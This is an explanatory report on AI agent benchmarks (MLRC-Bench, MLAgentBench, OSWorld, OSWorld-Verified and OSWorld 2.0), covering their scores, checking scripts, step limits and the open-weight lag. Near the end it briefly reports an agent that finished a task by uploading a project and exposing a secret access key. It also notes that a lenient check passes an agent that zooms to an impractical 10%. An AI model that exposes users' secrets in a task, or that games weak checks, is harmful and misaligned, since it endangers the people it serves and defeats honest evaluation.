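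MLRC-Bench asks agents for new research methods. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, took seven competitions from machine learning conferences and measured how much of the distance between a baseline and the best human entry an agent covered:

score = 100 × (agent − baseline) ÷ (best human − baseline)

An agent that matches the baseline gets 0, one that matches the best human gets 100, and a negative score means the agent made the baseline worse. All five models ran with MLAB, and the scores below are from the best of eight trials.

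| Model | Weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-exp-1206 | proprietary | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 5.4 |
| o3-mini | proprietary | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | proprietary | −5.2 |

Llama's second place is weak evidence that open-weight models have caught up, because the ranking depends heavily on single tasks. Claude scored −94.7 on machine unlearning, which aims to make a model forget some of its training data. Without that task, Claude would average 9.7 and Gemini 9.9, both well ahead of Llama's 6.3. Two thirds of Gemini's total came from rainfall prediction. The low scores overall are more reliable than the ranking, and a lack of ideas doesn't seem to be the only cause. GPT-4o's average fell from 5.4 to 3.5 when it received ideas from successful human solutions, which suggests that it also had trouble carrying ideas out.

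### Why these tests don't extend MLAgentBench's series

The CIFAR-10 run counted as a success even though its classifier was wrong on more than a third of the images. Such a classifier would be very unlikely to win a Kaggle medal, which is the standard for success on MLE-bench. The drop from Claude 3 Opus's 37.5% on MLAgentBench to o1-preview's 16.9% on MLE-bench a few months later is therefore not evidence that agents got worse, and a trend line from 37.5% to 80.0% would be just as misleading. RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench don't report success rates in their main results.

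Running the same agents on two benchmarks would help readers compare their scores. MLAgentBench, MLE-bench and MLRC-Bench share a scaffold, but none of the seven models in the 2024 version of MLAgentBench appears in the first results of the other two. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would be good models to run on MLAgentBench, since both have scores on the other two. This needn't be expensive, as a single MLAgentBench run cost a few dollars in 2023.

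## OSWorld: from 12% to above the human baseline on desktop tasks

OSWorld scores run from April 2024 to September 2026, a much longer record than AgentBench or MLAgentBench has. The tasks, checking scripts and usual step limit all changed during that time, so better models account for only part of the rise.

### A desktop task from start to finish

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks for Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Of these, 268 involve one application, such as the Chrome browser or the image editor GIMP, and 101 involve several. Thirty tasks are impossible, for example because the user wants a feature that doesn't exist, and the agent passes by declaring the task infeasible. Many teams skip eight tasks that need Google Drive and run the other 361. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, allows this on the benchmark's official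 page, *OSWorld*.

One short task begins with a spreadsheet open at 260% zoom. The user complains that the cells are too big to click on and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The agent gets a screenshot of the whole desktop. In some set-ups it also gets the accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons, menus and other elements on the screen with their positions. The agent replies with Python code that controls the mouse and keyboard, such as click(300, 540), which clicks the point at those coordinates. It might click on the zoom bar, see in the next screenshot that the cells have shrunk, and output DONE.

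A script then reads the zoom level and passes the run if it has gone down. The script doesn't check how the agent zoomed out, or whether it zoomed out only "a little". Epoch AI found that an agent could zoom out to an impractical 10% and still pass. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different checking functions for OSWorld. Other functions compare an edited file with a correct copy, or look for Amazon cookies that the agent should have deleted.

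### The first results

In the 2024 tests, agents had up to 15 steps per task. GPT-4 scored highest, at 12.24%, using the accessibility tree without screenshots. With screenshots alone, the best model reached 5.8%. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the model had written a correct plan.

The best open-weight model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 2.98%. GPT-4's score was about four times as high, much like its early lead on AgentBench.

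The human baseline is 72.36%, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. The computer science students who set it had basic computer skills but had not used the applications or seen the tasks before. They completed about 85% of the tasks that take people under a minute and about half of those that take more than three minutes. Experienced users of the software would probably have done better.

### What the July 2025 release repaired

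XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing some 300 problems that AI companies and other users had reported. Some tasks had broken because websites had changed. Shopping sites blocked agents as bots, and speedtest.net had removed the export function that one task required. Other tasks started before an application had finished loading.

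Some checks also rejected correct work. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, with an empty line between them. The spacing of the empty line shouldn't matter, but the original check accepted only one setting. The benchmark also listed changing the background of the code editor VS Code as impossible, but models found an extension that could do it.

XLANG Lab mostly changed the checking scripts and edited instructions only when it had to, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable. However, Epoch AI found that the release had updated most task instructions, and that XLANG Lab had changed another 10% of them since.

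The repair may have made the benchmark slightly easier. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies with models on the leaderboard reported many of the problems, and a company has more reason to report a check that wrongly fails its model than one that wrongly passes it. The effect was probably small, at least for OpenAI's computer-use agent. With 50 steps, it scored 32.6% before the repair, and the version OpenAI offered to developers scored 31.3% afterwards.

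XLANG Lab also began running submitted agents itself and publishing the results as verified scores. Before that, teams sometimes ran altered copies of the tasks, which made their scores hard to compare.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table lists leading scores and their test conditions. The results for CoACT-1, Agent S3, Intelligence-Indeed Agent and Claude Fable 5 come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of XLANG Lab's verified results. The other scores after 2024 come from Steel.dev, which tracks published results, and the 2024 score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. A dash means these trackers list no step limit. A "framework" is a more elaborate scaffold that organizes one or more models into a workflow.

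| Date | Agent | Version | Step limit | Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | original | 15 | single model, text only | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | original | — | single model | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | original | 50 | single model | 32.6% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | Verified | 150 | framework that can run code | 60.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 100 | single model | 61.4% |
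| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | Verified | 100 | framework, ten attempts | 69.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | — | single model | 66.3% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Verified | 100 | framework, ten attempts | 72.6% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Verified | — | single model | 72.7% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Verified | — | single model | 75.0% |
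| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 100 | single model, revised scaffold | 83.4% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Verified | 100 | framework that can run code | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 100 | single model | 86.0% |

Two of the early agents scored higher in other settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 22.0% in the extended setting (LLM Stats, *OSWorld Extended*), and OpenAI reported 38.1% for Operator with a different step limit.

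The 2026 AI Index used Claude Opus 4.5's score of 66.3%, about 92% of the human baseline. The rise from 12% to 66% took about 19 months, from April 2024 to November 2025, though some press accounts say it took one year. Their figure is close, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still at 14.9% thirteen months before Opus 4.5 came out. Agent S3 had already reached 69.9%, so 66.3% wasn't the highest score of 2025.

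Part of the rise comes from allowing agents more steps. In the verified runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Even at the original limit of 15 steps, the best score had more than tripled by October 2025, and a framework called GBOX Agent reached 64.2% a month later. Extra steps don't help every model, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 36% with either 50 or 100.

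Scaffolds also affect scores, although less than on MLE-bench, where a different scaffold multiplied GPT-4o's medal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in its verified run, 78.5% with a scaffold Anthropic had revised, and 81.5% in the Pointer Agent framework. Anthropic's revision, which fixed a zoom tool and let the model write more per turn, probably accounts for a good part of the jump from GPT-5.4's 75.0% to Claude Opus 4.8's 83.4%.

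When agents passed the human baseline depends on which results count. The AGI Company reported 76.3% for its OSAgent in October 2025. The first verified score above the baseline was 72.6% in December, by Agent S3, which made ten attempts at each task and led by less than one task. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the baseline as a single model in February 2026, also by about one task. Margins this small mean very little, because the students attempted the tasks before the repair. By May 2026 the lead was too large for this difference to matter much.

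### What a high score measures

Epoch AI reviewed every OSWorld task in 2025 and found that almost half need little or no use of the graphical interface. An agent can do about 15% of the tasks entirely in a terminal. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. For example, one task is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. An agent can write a short script to do this, where a person would use a mouse and keyboard.

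A higher OSWorld score may therefore reflect better programming instead of better use of menus and buttons. Frameworks with a separate tool for running code score well on the leaderboard, but models without that tool can still sometimes use code instead of the interface. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for editing spreadsheets when its scaffold had no code-running tool.

Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the answer key gives 24.93 where Epoch AI calculated 25.27. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the check also requires noon pickup and return times, which the user never mentioned. Tasks that use live websites, about 10% of the total, can become harder or impossible when a site changes.

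If agents failed every faulty task, the highest possible score would be about 90%, which Intelligence-Indeed Agent has already reached. Scores could go higher because some faulty checks are too lenient and XLANG Lab keeps fixing tasks. Still, OSWorld no longer separates the best models well. In June 2026 scores collected by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had 85.0% and the earlier Mythos Preview 85.4%, a difference of one or two tasks.

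### How far open-weight models trail

In the verified runs of July 2025, ByteDance's open-weight UI-TARS-72B scored 27.1% and OpenCUA-32B, from a team that included XLANG Lab, scored 34.8%. Claude Sonnet 4, the best single proprietary model, scored 43.9%. Open-weight scores then rose quickly. One way to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones is to find the first single proprietary model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model.

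| Open-weight model | Success rate | Earlier proprietary model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B, July 2025 | 34.8% | Operator, January 2025 (38.1%) | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 63.3% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (66.3%) | 2 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 73.1% | GPT-5.4, March 2026 (75.0%) | 1.5 months |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | 82.0% | Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 (83.4%) | 4 months |

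The lag in 2026 was therefore roughly two to four months. The estimate is rough because the scaffolds and step limits differ, and Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2.6-Pro doesn't state a step limit. Including OSAgent would lengthen Kimi K2.6's lag to six months, but OSAgent's developer hasn't disclosed the underlying model.

Scores can also differ widely even with a short lag. When the larger OpenCUA-72B reached 45.0% in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already 16 points ahead.

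The table omits two strong models because it is unclear whether their developers released the tested weights. H Company's Holo3-35B-A3B scored 80.4% in April 2026, slightly above the 79.6% that Anthropic first reported for Mythos Preview. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 86.1% in August, level with Claude Fable 5. Alibaba has published weights for a related text-only model, but the tested model works from images. If either model counts as open-weight, the lag on OSWorld was at times almost zero.

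### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a separate benchmark of 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as an original OSWorld task. The benchmark also avoids some of the problems that Epoch AI found. Agents use 31 websites that run on the benchmark's own servers, so a company can't break a task by redesigning its site, and the team audited the tasks for checks that were too strict or too lenient.

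In one task, the agent must file an expense claim. It reads the company's rules, finds receipts in an email account, matches them with bank charges and looks up missing employee details in an old report. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If the records conflict, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by another language model.

OSWorld 2.0 has two main measures. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, with some checkpoints weighted more than others. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, so an agent that misses one gets a nearly perfect partial score for that task but no credit for full completion. The measures are easy to confuse in news about new models because Epoch AI charts full completion, while OpenAI reports only the partial score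 for its newest models.

In the first results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at a cost of about $72 per task. Full completion rates fell sharply on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Agents usually handled individual clicks and commands well, but they lost track of requirements, missed new messages, guessed instead of asking, and spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing mistakes.

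Length alone doesn't always lower scores this much. Tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) average nine subgoals that build on one another, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on them, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly since June. The latest scores below come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Steel.dev and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
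|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI leaderboard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI leaderboard |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | 72.6% | tasks that need no internet access |
| Gemini 4 Argon | — | 69.2% | tasks that need no internet access |

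These results don't give a reliable ranking. The Snorkel AI leaderboard has a second entry for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with only 31.4% full completion and a partial score of 68.3%. Different releases of the benchmark may explain the gap, since the August release changed tasks and grading. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is more informative, because OpenAI compares their partial scores (72.6% and 70.2%) on the same offline tasks.

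Agents still bypass the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to other programs. Agents can also complete a task unsafely. In one example, an agent uploaded a software project and exposed a secret access key stored in the project's files.

The gap between proprietary and open-weight models was also wider on the longer tasks. Kimi K2.6 had come within about ten points of Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified. On OSWorld 2.0, it fully completed 4.6% of tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 18.5%, with both models limited to one action per step. But by early September 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) listed a partial score of 58.3% for the next model in the series, Kimi K3, up from 22.1% for K2.6 and slightly above the 54.8% that Opus 4.8 had reached in June.
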